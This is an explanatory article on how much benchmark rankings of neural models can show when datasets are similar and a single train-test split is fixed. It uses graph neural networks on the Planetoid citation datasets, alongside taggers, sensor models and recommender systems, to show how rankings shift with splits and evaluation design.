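# What benchmark comparisons of neural models can conclude when the datasets are alike and the train-test split is fixed

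## What does a benchmark ranking of neural models claim?

A benchmark in machine learning is a shared test on which researchers compare models that learn from data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its four parts: a prediction task, a standard dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a measure of success such as the share of correct answers, and a public ranking of the scores. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, adopted this format in the late 1980s. Researchers had long promised to solve problems such as translation within a few years, and the agency needed a way to tell whether they were making progress. Benchmarks have since become the main way to judge neural networks, which learn by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights.

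A paper that introduces a new network usually reports that the network beat older ones on a few datasets, then states the result in general terms. For example, *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) says that its approach "outperforms related methods by a significant margin". *GraphNetz* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) describes the typical paper as one that trains a few models on a few datasets, gives one test accuracy for each pairing, and concludes that one model "outperforms" another. That conclusion can mean at least four different things.

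### Four claims in one sentence

A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns training data into a predictor, including the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), the tuning and the rule for when to stop. A *trained model* is the predictor that one run of this procedure produces. The *seed* is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A *split* divides the dataset into training examples, validation examples for choosing settings, and test examples for the final score. The *training pipeline* is every part of the learning algorithm except the architecture: the optimiser that adjusts the weights, the preprocessing, the regularisation that discourages memorising, the stopping rule, and the search for good hyperparameters (the settings that training does not learn).

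"Model A outperforms model B" can then stand for any of these claims, from the narrowest to the broadest:

1. The score claim: this trained model A scored higher than this trained model B on this test set.
2. The algorithm claim: the learning algorithm behind A does better on this data source than the one behind B, whichever examples chance puts into the training and test sets.
3. The family claim: A's algorithm does better on datasets of this kind, including those that nobody has tried.
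4. The use claim: A will do better when someone puts it to work.

The score claim only reports a recorded result, so it needs no statistics. Extending it to new examples, even from the same source, requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three that suffice: the test data are independent of the models, they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The number of examples matters because a model's score depends on which ones are drawn. If its true accuracy is 80 per cent, its score on 1,000 independent test examples will have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points from sampling alone.

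*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the difference between the score claim and the algorithm claim with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one trained classifier and wants to know how good that classifier is. A junk-mail filter keeps learning from each customer's mail after it is sold, so the company that makes it has to choose the better learning algorithm. Most research papers are in the second position, because their readers will run the method again on their own data rather than reuse the trained weights.

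Dietterich also separated questions about one application domain from questions about many. He asked which of two algorithms will do better on examples from new domains, and called this "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". The family claim answers this question. Its sample is made up of datasets, so adding test examples from one dataset does not enlarge it. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of data tables that contain text, explicitly treats its datasets as draws from an unknown population of datasets and estimates how close its ranking comes to the ranking over that population.

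The claim about use is broader still, because the data in use may differ from anything in the benchmark. But it does not always depend on the earlier claims. The blood-cell company can go straight from a score to a prediction about use if its test cells resemble the ones hospitals will send. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports an inference only together with stated assumptions, and that a broader inference needs more of them. Researchers have often left these assumptions unstated. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024, most of them about language processing. One recurring complaint in those papers is that researchers make broader claims about their models than the evaluation tasks can support.

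### What a single score estimates

The algorithm claim has an exact form. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, define the expected risk of a learning algorithm $F$ as

$$
R^*_{n}(F) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{test}}}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,R_{D_{\text{test}}}\big(F(D_{\text{train}},\xi)\big)\,\big]\big]\Big]
$$

Here $D_{\text{train}}$ is a training set of fixed size $n$, $\xi$ stands for the random choices that the seed fixes, and $F(D_{\text{train}},\xi)$ is the resulting trained model. The term $R_{D_{\text{test}}}$ is that model's average error on a test set. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and the formula is easiest to read starting with the innermost term.

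The innermost average is over seeds: the model is trained repeatedly on the same data with new random choices, and the results are averaged. The middle average is over training sets, because a different sample of the same size from the same source would have produced a different model, and an algorithm should not get credit for doing well only with a lucky sample. The outer average is over test data, so that the result describes the whole source rather than the examples in one test set. The algorithm claim is that $R^*_n$ is lower for A than for B. Because $R^*_n$ is defined for training sets of size $n$, the claim applies only to that size, and the order could reverse with more data.

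One split with one seed gives a single draw from all this:

$$
\hat{R} \;=\; R_{D_{\text{test}}}\big(F(D_{\text{train}},\xi)\big)
$$

Repeating the run with new seeds improves the estimate of only the innermost average, and the other two still rest on one draw each. Kipf and Welling, for example, averaged 100 runs with random initial weights on one split, which carefully measures how their algorithm performs on that split.

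Tuning is part of $F$. Eve and colleagues include hyperparameter search, early stopping and the choice among saved versions of a network in the procedure, provided these steps use only the training data. A well-tuned A and a carelessly tuned B are therefore learning algorithms that differ in more than architecture. The formula gives a valid comparison of the two, but any difference it finds may not be due to their architectures.

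### Graphs, with Cora as the example

Much of the evidence on the value of benchmark rankings comes from neural networks that work on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with links (edges) between them. In Cora, one of the field's standard datasets, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the links are citations, which researchers treat as running both ways. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) reports 5,278 distinct links, while older papers give 5,429. Each paper in Cora has one of seven subject labels and a list of 1,433 numbers that records the words in it. *Node classification* is the task of predicting those labels when only a few of them are available for training.

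A *graph neural network* (GNN) computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, one layer does this for node $i$:

$$
h_i' \;=\; \sigma\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,N(i)\,\cup\,\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}\;h_j\,W\Big)
$$

The layer multiplies the current feature vector $h_j$ of each neighbour, and of the node itself, by the same weight matrix $W$, which training adjusts. It divides each product by a factor that depends on the two nodes' link counts, $d_i$ and $d_j$ (including each node's link to itself), so that heavily cited papers do not dominate. It then adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. After one layer, a paper's vector includes information from the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. After two layers, the depth that Kipf and Welling used, it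 includes information from papers up to two citations away. Other GNNs combine the vectors differently. GraphSAGE, introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), samples a fixed number of neighbours, summarises their vectors, and joins the summary to the node's own vector before applying the weights.

Mixing in the neighbours helps most obviously when they have the same label. *Homophily* is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, and the usual measure is the fraction of links that join two nodes of one class:

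$$
h \;=\; \frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}
$$

where $E$ is the set of links and $y_u$ is the label of node $u$. For Cora $h$ is 0.81, according to *GraphIP-Bench*. *Distilling Graph Geometry* (2026) gives 0.80, because it keeps only the largest connected piece of the graph, with 2,485 papers. So about four citations in five stay within a subject. *Heterophily* is the absence or reverse of this tendency. Neither word has anything to do with *dataset homogeneity*, which here means likeness among the datasets of a benchmark in source, task or structure.

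Graphs also complicate the idea of unseen test data. In the *transductive* setting, the graph used for training includes the test nodes with their features and links, but not their labels. A GCN that trains on Cora therefore uses the words of the test papers from the first step. In the *inductive* setting, the test nodes are absent until training is over. Hamilton and colleagues tested GraphSAGE this way, on new nodes in growing networks of posts and papers and on entire protein graphs not used in training. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use "inductive" only for entire unseen graphs, but the wider sense, which also covers new nodes, is more useful for judging benchmarks.

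Some methods can only work transductively, because they learn a separate vector for each node and have none for a node added after training. For most GNNs, the experimenter chooses between the transductive and inductive settings. Hamilton and colleagues built an inductive version of the GCN, and other researchers have run GraphSAGE transductively.

The formula for expected risk fits a transductive test only loosely, because it assumes independent examples and the nodes of a graph are linked. With a single graph, the average over training sets becomes an average over choices of which nodes are labeled.

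### The Planetoid split

The citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed usually come with one particular split. Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016) made it to test their method, Planetoid, in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*. For each dataset, they randomly drew 20 nodes per class for training and 1,000 nodes for testing, and left the rest unlabeled. They gave every method the same split and tuned on a different split.

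Kipf and Welling kept the split and added 500 validation nodes for choosing hyperparameters. They also copied most of their competitors' scores from the earlier paper. Copying scores is legitimate only if the split stays the same, so later authors had a good reason to keep it. Kipf and Welling also ran their own network on ten random splits, but they didn't run the competing methods on them, so the comparison between methods used only the fixed split. The sizes below come from *Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning* (2026), and the homophily values come from *GraphIP-Bench*.

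| Dataset | Nodes | Classes | Training / validation / test nodes | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 140 / 500 / 1,000 | 0.81 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 6 | 120 / 500 / 1,000 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 3 | 60 / 500 / 1,000 | 0.80 |

The validation set is unusually large, at several times the size of the training set. On Cora, an algorithm that trains on 140 labels and tunes on the 500 validation labels has used 640 labels for the purposes of the risk formula.

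By 2018 several prominent GNNs had appeared with results on this one split. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) says this was partly because researchers copied the settings of earlier papers, which looked standard. Software then made the habit easy to keep. PyTorch Geometric, the most widely used library for GNN research, loads the three datasets through *torch_geometric.datasets.Planetoid*, which returns the fixed split by default.

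Papers from 2026 differ in whether they keep the split fixed. *Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning*, from October, varies the seed five times but not the split. Even da Costa and Modenesi, whose software is meant to bring proper statistics to GNN comparisons, use the Planetoid split for node classification and vary only the seed. By contrast, *Local Evidence and Geometric Readout Repair in Trained GNNs* (2026) replaces the Planetoid split with ten random splits, and *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (2026) drops it because a single split cannot show how much scores vary between splits.

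### Where the four restrictions bite

A comparison on the Planetoid datasets can combine four restrictions, and they do not all stand in the way of the same claim.

Results from a fixed split cannot establish the algorithm claim. However many seeds a paper reports, it uses one training set and one test set per dataset, so the gap between A and B may be specific to the nodes in those sets. Shchur and colleagues found that using a different split of the same datasets can change the models' ranking.

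When the datasets in a benchmark are alike, the ranking can't support a claim about a whole family of datasets, or at least the family must be smaller. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are all citation networks with word features, and their homophily lies between 0.74 and 0.81. Winning on all three is therefore closer to passing one test three times than to passing three different tests. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues make a related complaint that benchmarks across graph learning favour narrow domains.

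Transductive testing cannot support the use claim when new nodes arrive after training, as when a library adds new papers or a shop gains customers. This problem does not arise when the task is to fill in missing labels in a finished archive, because the benchmark has the same form as that task.

Training every model with the same pipeline also limits what a ranking can show, though this is less obvious because a shared pipeline looks fair. Shchur and colleagues used one because the original papers had trained their networks very differently. The GCN ran for at most 200 passes over the training data, while the graph attention network could run for up to 100,000, stopping early only after 100 passes without improvement on the validation nodes. Such differences make it impossible to attribute a higher score to the architecture. But a shared pipeline may suit A better than B. The result then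 supports the algorithm claim only for each architecture combined with that pipeline, not for the architectures themselves, which are what the names A and B usually mean. It also gives weaker support to the use claim, since an engineer who meant to deploy B would tune the pipeline for B.

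## How much does a ranking change when only the split changes?

Changing the split often reorders methods that score within a point or two of each other, but larger gaps usually remain. The best-known evidence comes from Shchur and colleagues, who tested four GNN architectures: the GCN; GraphSAGE; the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; and the mixture model network (MoNet), which generalises the GCN by learning its filters. They ran three variants of GraphSAGE that summarise the neighbours differently. They also ran four baselines, two of which, logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network), used only each node's own features. The other two were versions of label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, and used only the graph.

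### From one split to a hundred

In their simplest test, Shchur and colleagues ran four of the GNNs on the Planetoid split and then on one other random split with the same numbers of nodes. On the Planetoid split, GAT led on Cora with 82.8 per cent and on CiteSeer with 71.0, and the GCN led on PubMed with 79.0. On the other split, the GCN led on Cora and CiteSeer, and MoNet led on PubMed.

They then ran all ten methods on eight datasets, with 100 random splits of each dataset and 20 initialisations per split, though one method ran out of memory on one dataset. The datasets were the three Planetoid networks, a larger version of Cora, two networks of co-authors, and two networks of Amazon products that customers buy together. Each split had 20 training nodes and 30 validation nodes per class and used the rest for testing, so the sizes differ from those in the Planetoid split. The table gives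 test accuracy in per cent for the GNNs that appeared in both experiments. The ± figure is the standard deviation over splits and initialisations.

| Dataset | Evaluation | GCN | GAT | MoNet | GraphSAGE (max-pool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Planetoid split | 81.9 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 77.4 |
| | One other split | 79.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 74.5 |
| | Mean of 100 splits | 81.5 ± 1.3 | 81.8 ± 1.3 | 81.3 ± 1.3 | 76.6 ± 1.9 |
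| CiteSeer | Planetoid split | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| | One other split | 68.6 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| | Mean of 100 splits | 71.9 ± 1.9 | 71.4 ± 1.9 | 71.2 ± 2.0 | 67.5 ± 2.3 |
| PubMed | Planetoid split | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| | One other split | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| | Mean of 100 splits | 77.8 ± 2.9 | 78.7 ± 2.3 | 78.6 ± 2.3 | 76.1 ± 2.3 |

On Cora, changing the split turned GAT's 0.9-point lead over the GCN into a 1.1-point deficit. Repeated runs on either split did not indicate that the ranking could reverse, because their standard deviation stayed below one point for both networks.

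The GCN, GAT and MoNet seem to be about level on these three datasets, with a single split ordering them more or less by chance. The 100-split average doesn't establish a winner either, since GAT leads by only 0.3 points on Cora and 0.1 on PubMed, while individual runs scatter by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The large gaps are harder to attribute to the split. On Cora, max-pool GraphSAGE trails the leader by more than four points in every row, and the best baseline, label propagation, averages only 74.4.

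Across all eight datasets, the GCN had the best average rank, 2.3 among the ten models. MoNet and the mean variant of GraphSAGE followed with 2.7, and GAT had 3.6. Part of GAT's deficit comes from random seeds rather than splits. On the Amazon Photo network, 138 of its 2,000 runs scored below 40 per cent because of unlucky initial weights. These runs lowered its mean there to 85.7, more than five points below the GCN's, although the two medians were very close.

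In *Fast Graph Representation Learning with PyTorch Geometric*, Fey and Lenssen (2019) ran six GNNs 100 times on the Planetoid split and once on each of 100 random splits, which helps because a result from a single alternative split might be a fluke. All six scored lower on the random splits, on all three datasets. Their order stayed the same on Cora but changed a good deal on CiteSeer and PubMed, where the rank correlation between the two orders (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones) works out at 0.54 and 0.49. GAT rose from fifth place to second on both. APPNP, which makes a prediction for each node and then spreads the predictions through the graph, ranked first in every case except the Planetoid split of CiteSeer.

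The scores may be lower because the Planetoid split happens to be easy, or because researchers had tuned the methods on it. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Fey and Lenssen kept the hyperparameters as close as they could to those in the original papers.

On PubMed, both studies found the GCN ahead of GAT on the Planetoid split, by 2.0 points in one and 0.5 in the other, and GAT ahead by 0.9 points over random splits. On CiteSeer, Shchur and colleagues found GAT ahead on the fixed split and the GCN ahead on average over random splits, whereas Fey and Lenssen found the reverse. The two teams trained the networks differently, and when methods are this close, training evidently matters as much as the split.

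### The test nodes are a small sample

Part of the movement comes from the size of the test set. When two models face the same test nodes, only the nodes on which exactly one of them is right affect the gap between their scores. Let $b$ be the share of test nodes that only model A classifies correctly and $c$ the share that only model B does. With $n$ independent test nodes, the gap and its standard error are

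$$
g = b - c, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(g) = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c) - (b-c)^2}{n}}
$$

GAT leads the GCN on Cora by $g = 0.009$, with $n = 1{,}000$. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10 per cent of the nodes, so that $b + c = 0.10$, the standard error of the gap is about 1.0 percentage point, slightly more than the gap itself. Of those 100 nodes, GAT is right on about 55 and the GCN on about 45. A fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses about 18 per cent of the time.

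The 10 per cent is an assumption, since the published scores do not include the disagreements between the models. At 5 per cent the standard error would be 0.7 points, and at 20 per cent it would be 1.4. Testing both models on the same nodes reduces the standard error, which would be about 1.7 points if each model had a separate test set.

This calculation is only a rough guide for graphs. Linked nodes share neighbours, so a model that misclassifies one paper is likely to misclassify the papers around it. A test set of 1,000 nodes therefore provides less information than 1,000 independent examples would, and the true standard error is probably larger. The calculation also treats the two trained models as fixed, but a new split would change them too.

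### The training nodes matter more when labels are few

The 100-split experiment on PubMed can isolate the effect of the training nodes. Each split used 60 nodes for training and 90 for validation, so every test set contained more than 99 per cent of the same 19,717 nodes. The test set hardly varied, yet the GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Initial weights cannot account for much of that, because repeated runs of the GCN on a single PubMed split varied by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. Most of the spread must come from the choice of the few labelled nodes.

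Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, offer a theory of why this choice matters. They consider a GNN that first mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours and then classifies the result. Let $z_v$ be the mixed features of node $v$. They measure how far a group $T$ of test nodes lies from the set $S$ of training nodes by

$$
d(T, S) = \max_{t \in T}\; \min_{s \in S}\; \lVert z_t - z_s \rVert
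$$

The distance $d(T, S)$ is the largest distance from any test node in the group to its nearest training node. Ma and colleagues' upper bound on the group's error includes a term proportional to $d(T, S)$. The bound requires, among other things, that the probability of each label changes smoothly with the mixed features. An upper bound does not prove that models classify distant nodes less accurately, but Ma and colleagues also tested four GNNs on several datasets and found marked differences in accuracy between groups of test nodes, as the theory predicts.

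With 60 labels for almost 20,000 nodes, one draw can cover most kinds of paper while another leaves whole regions of the graph far from any label. That explains why all the scores move together. It may also explain why the order changes, because architectures mix features differently and the same 60 nodes could cover the graph well for one network and poorly for another.

### Test nodes differ in their neighbourhoods

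In graphs, test sets with the same mix of classes can also differ in homophily, which is how often nodes share a label with their neighbours. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* measures the effect on accuracy with 50 repetitions of four-fold cross-validation, which splits the nodes into four parts and tests on each in turn. This gave 200 test sets for each of nine pairings of a GNN with a dataset. In all nine, accuracy was higher on test sets with higher average homophily. For APPNP on Cora, one extra percentage point of homophily was associated with about 0.7 points more accuracy.

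Homophily accounted for between 2 and 29 per cent of the variance in accuracy. The highest figure was for APPNP on Cora, and the lowest was on Actor, a network with little homophily. These figures are too low to support the paper's claim that mismatched homophily is a primary driver of the variation between splits.

The same study compared three ways of dividing the nodes: at random, with balanced classes, and with balanced homophily and classes. On 8 of 15 datasets, the best of seven architectures depended on the method of division. Many of these changes were between architectures that were nearly tied. On PubMed, for example, GPR-GNN led H2GCN by 0.01 points with random division and trailed it by 0.11 with balanced classes. Each score is an average over four test sets, so a second random division might also have reversed their order.

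A small gap can still be reliable. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) measures the benefit of first training a network on the graph without labels. On Coauthor CS and on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, the differences were close to zero and changed sign from split to split. On the Minesweeper dataset, a graph Transformer trained in this way beat fixed features on all ten splits, by only 0.28 to 0.67 points of ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes. A single split could not have shown that the sign of this difference was consistent.

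### The effect is not peculiar to graphs

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, studied part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers had compared taggers for years on one standard split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018 whose developers had claimed the best result on that split, and managed to run six, of which only Flair is a neural network. They reproduced the published ranking on the standard split.

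They also applied McNemar's test, which considers only the words that exactly one of two taggers gets right and checks whether one tagger gets more of them right than chance would explain. With almost 130,000 test words, every difference was statistically significant. They then drew 20 random splits and repeated the test on each, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of trials. They did the same with OntoNotes, a version of much of the same text with revised labels.

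| Older and newer tagger | Newer tagger's lead on the standard split (points) | Random splits with a significant lead, original labels | Random splits with a significant lead, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

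Most of the ranking stayed the same, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS did not hold. On OntoNotes, the Stanford tagger scored lower than LAPOS on 14 of the 20 splits. Yet on the standard split, its lead was statistically significant and larger than two other leads that did hold. A significance test on one split accounts only for the chance that a different sample of words would have reversed the result for those two trained taggers, not for a change in the training text.

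Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger's advantage was "overfit to the standard split", although chance in the choice of articles could produce the same pattern. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later compared six taggers by cross-validation on two datasets, using a method that can also show when two taggers are practically equivalent.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared how much different sources of chance affect results on five deep-learning tasks from vision, language and biology. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. To vary the data, they repeatedly drew a training set at random with replacement and tested on examples left out of it. This produced the largest variance. Changing the initial weights or the order of the training examples generally produced less than half as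 much. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

On their three classification tasks, a simple model that assumes a finite test set and independent errors roughly reproduced the variation due to the data. The number of test examples was apparently the limiting factor there, while on PubMed it was the small number of training labels. The two cases probably differ because training sets in vision and language are usually much larger than 60 examples.

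Bouthillier and colleagues also work out how little extra seeds on one split can help. If a single run has variance $\sigma^2$ and the runs have an average correlation $\rho$ because they share conditions such as the split, the average of $k$ runs has variance

$$
\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2
$$

As the number of runs grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. In their experiments, averaging up to 100 runs with different initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two runs that were independent in every respect, including the hyperparameter search. When only the data varied instead, the average was as precise as that of two to ten fully independent runs, depending on the task.

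*Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (Sportelli, Belcari and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods for separating healthy hazelnut kernels from defective ones. It used a small dataset of 799 images from 101 scans, and five splits that never divided a scan between training and testing. The seed for the initial weights stayed the same throughout. No method came first on every split. The method with the best average had a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on healthy and on defective kernels) of 86.3 per cent, but its score ranged from 83.8 to 88.9 across the splits.

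Each test set had roughly 25 healthy kernels, so one more mistake on a healthy kernel lowered the score by about two points. The average gap between first and second place was 1.2 points, less than the effect of one such mistake per test set.

Sportelli and colleagues also found that the methods' scores tended to rise and fall together across splits. A hard test set lowers every method's score, and much of that effect cancels when two methods are compared on it. The five-point range therefore exaggerates the uncertainty about which method is better. A ranking depends on the difference between two methods' scores, so its uncertainty comes from how much that difference varies from split to split.

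Averaging over datasets can also cancel the noise of single splits. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark for models of tabular data with up to 60 splits per dataset. Using only one split per dataset changed the models' average win rates by well under 1 per cent and left the overall leaderboard intact, but the order of models on individual datasets became noticeably less stable. A single split may therefore be enough to rank models across a broad collection of tables, but this result gives little support to a single-split ranking on Cora alone or on three citation networks.

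### The case for a fixed split

A fixed split lets later papers reuse earlier scores, as Kipf and Welling did. In link prediction, the task of finding missing links in a graph, published scores on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed were hard to compare because some papers had used one fixed split with ten seeds and others had used ten random splits. Even the papers with random splits used different data, since one kept only the largest connected piece of each graph and another kept everything. *LPFormer* (2023) therefore went back to a fixed split on which a single study had run all the methods. Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024), in *Graph as a Feature*, likewise accept that comparing old methods with new ones requires some continuity of datasets, but warn that reusing the same training nodes invites overfitting to them.

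Bouthillier and colleagues accept that competing algorithms should be given the same examples. But they argue that the comparison is ultimately about the source of the data, and one training set and one test set are only a sample from it.

Researchers can avoid relying on a single split by publishing a set of splits and running every method on all of them. Later papers can then still copy earlier scores, and the difficulty of each split still cancels out between methods. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* notes that several graph datasets, including Actor and Squirrel, already come with ten fixed splits. Publishing the split files matters too, because a written description alone makes an exact comparison difficult. The Amazon and co-author networks that Shchur and colleagues introduced came with only a description of how to divide the nodes. Old scores on the Planetoid split would not carry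 over to a new set of splits, so someone would have to rerun the older methods once.

The other argument for a single split is that it takes less computation. Gorman and Bedrick needed a large computing grid to retrain Flair on 20 splits and doubted that many researchers could do the same. This argument is weak for smaller models. The entire hazelnut benchmark, with 17 methods, five splits and two versions of the labels, took 38 minutes. The argument is also weak when researchers already repeat their runs with new seeds, because they can give each seed a different split without adding runs. A new hyperparameter search for every split, however, takes much more computing time. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours with one shared search.

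## What do random splits and transductive tests leave untested?

Repeating a comparison on many random splits makes the result more precise, but every split draws its training and test examples from the same pool. Random splits therefore can't show how a model will do on next year's data, an untested phone, or articles from another newspaper.

Some simple algebra shows what this means for a ranking. Let $a_P(F)$ be the expected accuracy of a learning algorithm $F$ on the source $P$ that supplied the benchmark. Let $a_Q(F)$ be its accuracy, after the same training, on the data $Q$ that it meets in use. The accuracy it loses in the move is $\delta(F) = a_P(F) - a_Q(F)$, so

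$$
a_Q(A) - a_Q(B) \;=\; \big[a_P(A) - a_P(B)\big] \;-\; \big[\delta(A) - \delta(B)\big]
$$

Extra random splits give a better estimate of $a_P(A) - a_P(B)$, but no information about $\delta(A) - \delta(B)$. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on random splits. If A loses 10 points on new data and B loses 6, B leads by 2 points there. If both lose 30 points, A keeps its lead, although neither may be good enough to use. So a large fall in scores is not by itself evidence that the ranking was wrong.

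### Splits by time, group and scaffold

Researchers can estimate $\delta$ by holding out examples that differ from the training data in the way future data will. A *temporal split* trains on earlier examples and tests on later ones. A *group split* keeps everything from one person, device or hospital on the same side of the split, so the model is tested on groups that were absent from training. The hazelnut benchmark used a group split, since it never divided a scan between training and testing.

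In chemistry, the usual groups are *scaffolds*, the rings and connecting chains that form a molecule's core. Larson and Shah (2026) explain in *Splytters* that collections of molecules contain many close variants of the same compound, so a random split mostly tests a model on variants of molecules from its training set. But chemists usually want predictions for new kinds of molecule. The MoleculeNet benchmark made scaffold splits standard, but they only partly solve the problem, because molecules with different scaffolds can still be very similar. Some chemists therefore group molecules by overall similarity, or train on older compounds and test on newer ones.

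Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how much a group split can change a ranking. Their models locate a person walking in a mine from the magnetic field that a smartphone records. They trained 112 configurations of one kind of recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, under three splits. The configurations differed in input features, network size and training settings. The random split mixed all the recordings. The cross-device split tested on a phone that had supplied no training data, and the cross-subject split tested on a new person with a new phone.

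The median precision, averaged over locations, was 0.992 on the random split, 0.797 on the new phone and 0.532 on the new person. The random-split ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the new-phone ranking and 0.30 with the new-person ranking.

Even these weak correlations came entirely from 16 configurations that used only the field's strength and scored close to zero on every split. Without them, the correlations were -0.05 and -0.11. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, higher random-split scores tended to go with lower scores on new phones and people (correlations of -0.56 and -0.65). The cross-device and cross-subject rankings had a correlation of 0.89, though some of this agreement was expected because both splits held out a phone.

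Overlapping windows are part of the explanation. The models classify windows of up to 700 consecutive readings. If each window starts one reading after the last, neighbouring 700-reading windows share 699 readings, and a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. A model can then score well by recognising a particular walk.

A random split can favor the set of inputs that does worse on new phones and with new people. In a second mine, adding the phone's orientation to the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by a median of 0.010 on the random split, but lowered it by 0.202 on a new phone and by 0.174 with a new person. The study compares versions of a single architecture, however, and rankings of different architectures may be more stable.

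Rankings of recommender systems changed less. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that predict which item a user will choose next. Of 75 recent papers it reviewed, 77.3 per cent held out each user's last choice and trained on the earlier ones. This *leave-one-out* split sets no common cutoff date for all users, so a model may have to predict what one user chose in March after training on what other users chose in June.

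Gusak and colleagues compared this split with temporal splits on eight datasets, using more than 200 configurations of three neural models. Their reference was a temporal split on which the models predicted each choice after the cut-off date in turn, with the user's whole history up to that point as input. The leave-one-out ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the reference ranking. (The score was NDCG@10, which rewards a model for placing the right item near the top of a list of ten.)

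Changing the prediction task after the cut-off had a larger effect. The correlation with the reference fell to 0.72 when the models had to predict only each user's first choice after the cut-off, and to 0.53 when they had to predict all the later choices at once. The first choice after a cut-off is unusual because it often begins a new visit. On the film-rating dataset MovieLens-20M, the median gap between this choice and the user's previous one was about 245 days, compared with 14 seconds for the choices in the reference test. A temporal split with the wrong prediction task can therefore distort a ranking more than leave-one-out does.

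The researchers also ranked the best configuration of each neural model together with a simple nearest-neighbour method. On most datasets, the ranking changed with the split and the task, but it stayed the same on two sets of Amazon reviews, one of beauty products and one of sports products.

A temporal split can also leave many users out of the test. With the most recent 10 per cent of choices held out, the test included only 10 to 44 per cent of the users, whereas leave-one-out included all of them. And a single cut-off date gives only one test period, which may be unusual. Gusak and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to use several consecutive periods instead.

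### Are adversarial splits more realistic?

Often nobody knows how future data will differ, so researchers can deliberately make the test set unlike the training set. This is called an *adversarial split*. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argued for adversarial splits in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, a reply to Gorman and Bedrick, who had recommended random splits over a single standard one. Søgaard and colleagues pointed out that people use a tagger on new text from similar sources, which is harder to tag than a reshuffled version of the old collection.

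One study compared several kinds of split on seven language tasks, including part-of-speech tagging and headline writing. One split put the longest sentences in the test set. To make an adversarial split, the researchers represented the examples as points in space, picked one at random, and used those nearest to it as the test set. They then checked each split against a new sample from a similar source, such as reports from another news organisation, the next day's tweets or a later year's headlines.

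The models scored better on random splits than on new samples in all seven tasks. The gap was largest in a test of whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. There, the model removed 81 per cent of a random baseline's error on random splits, but only 45 per cent on new samples.

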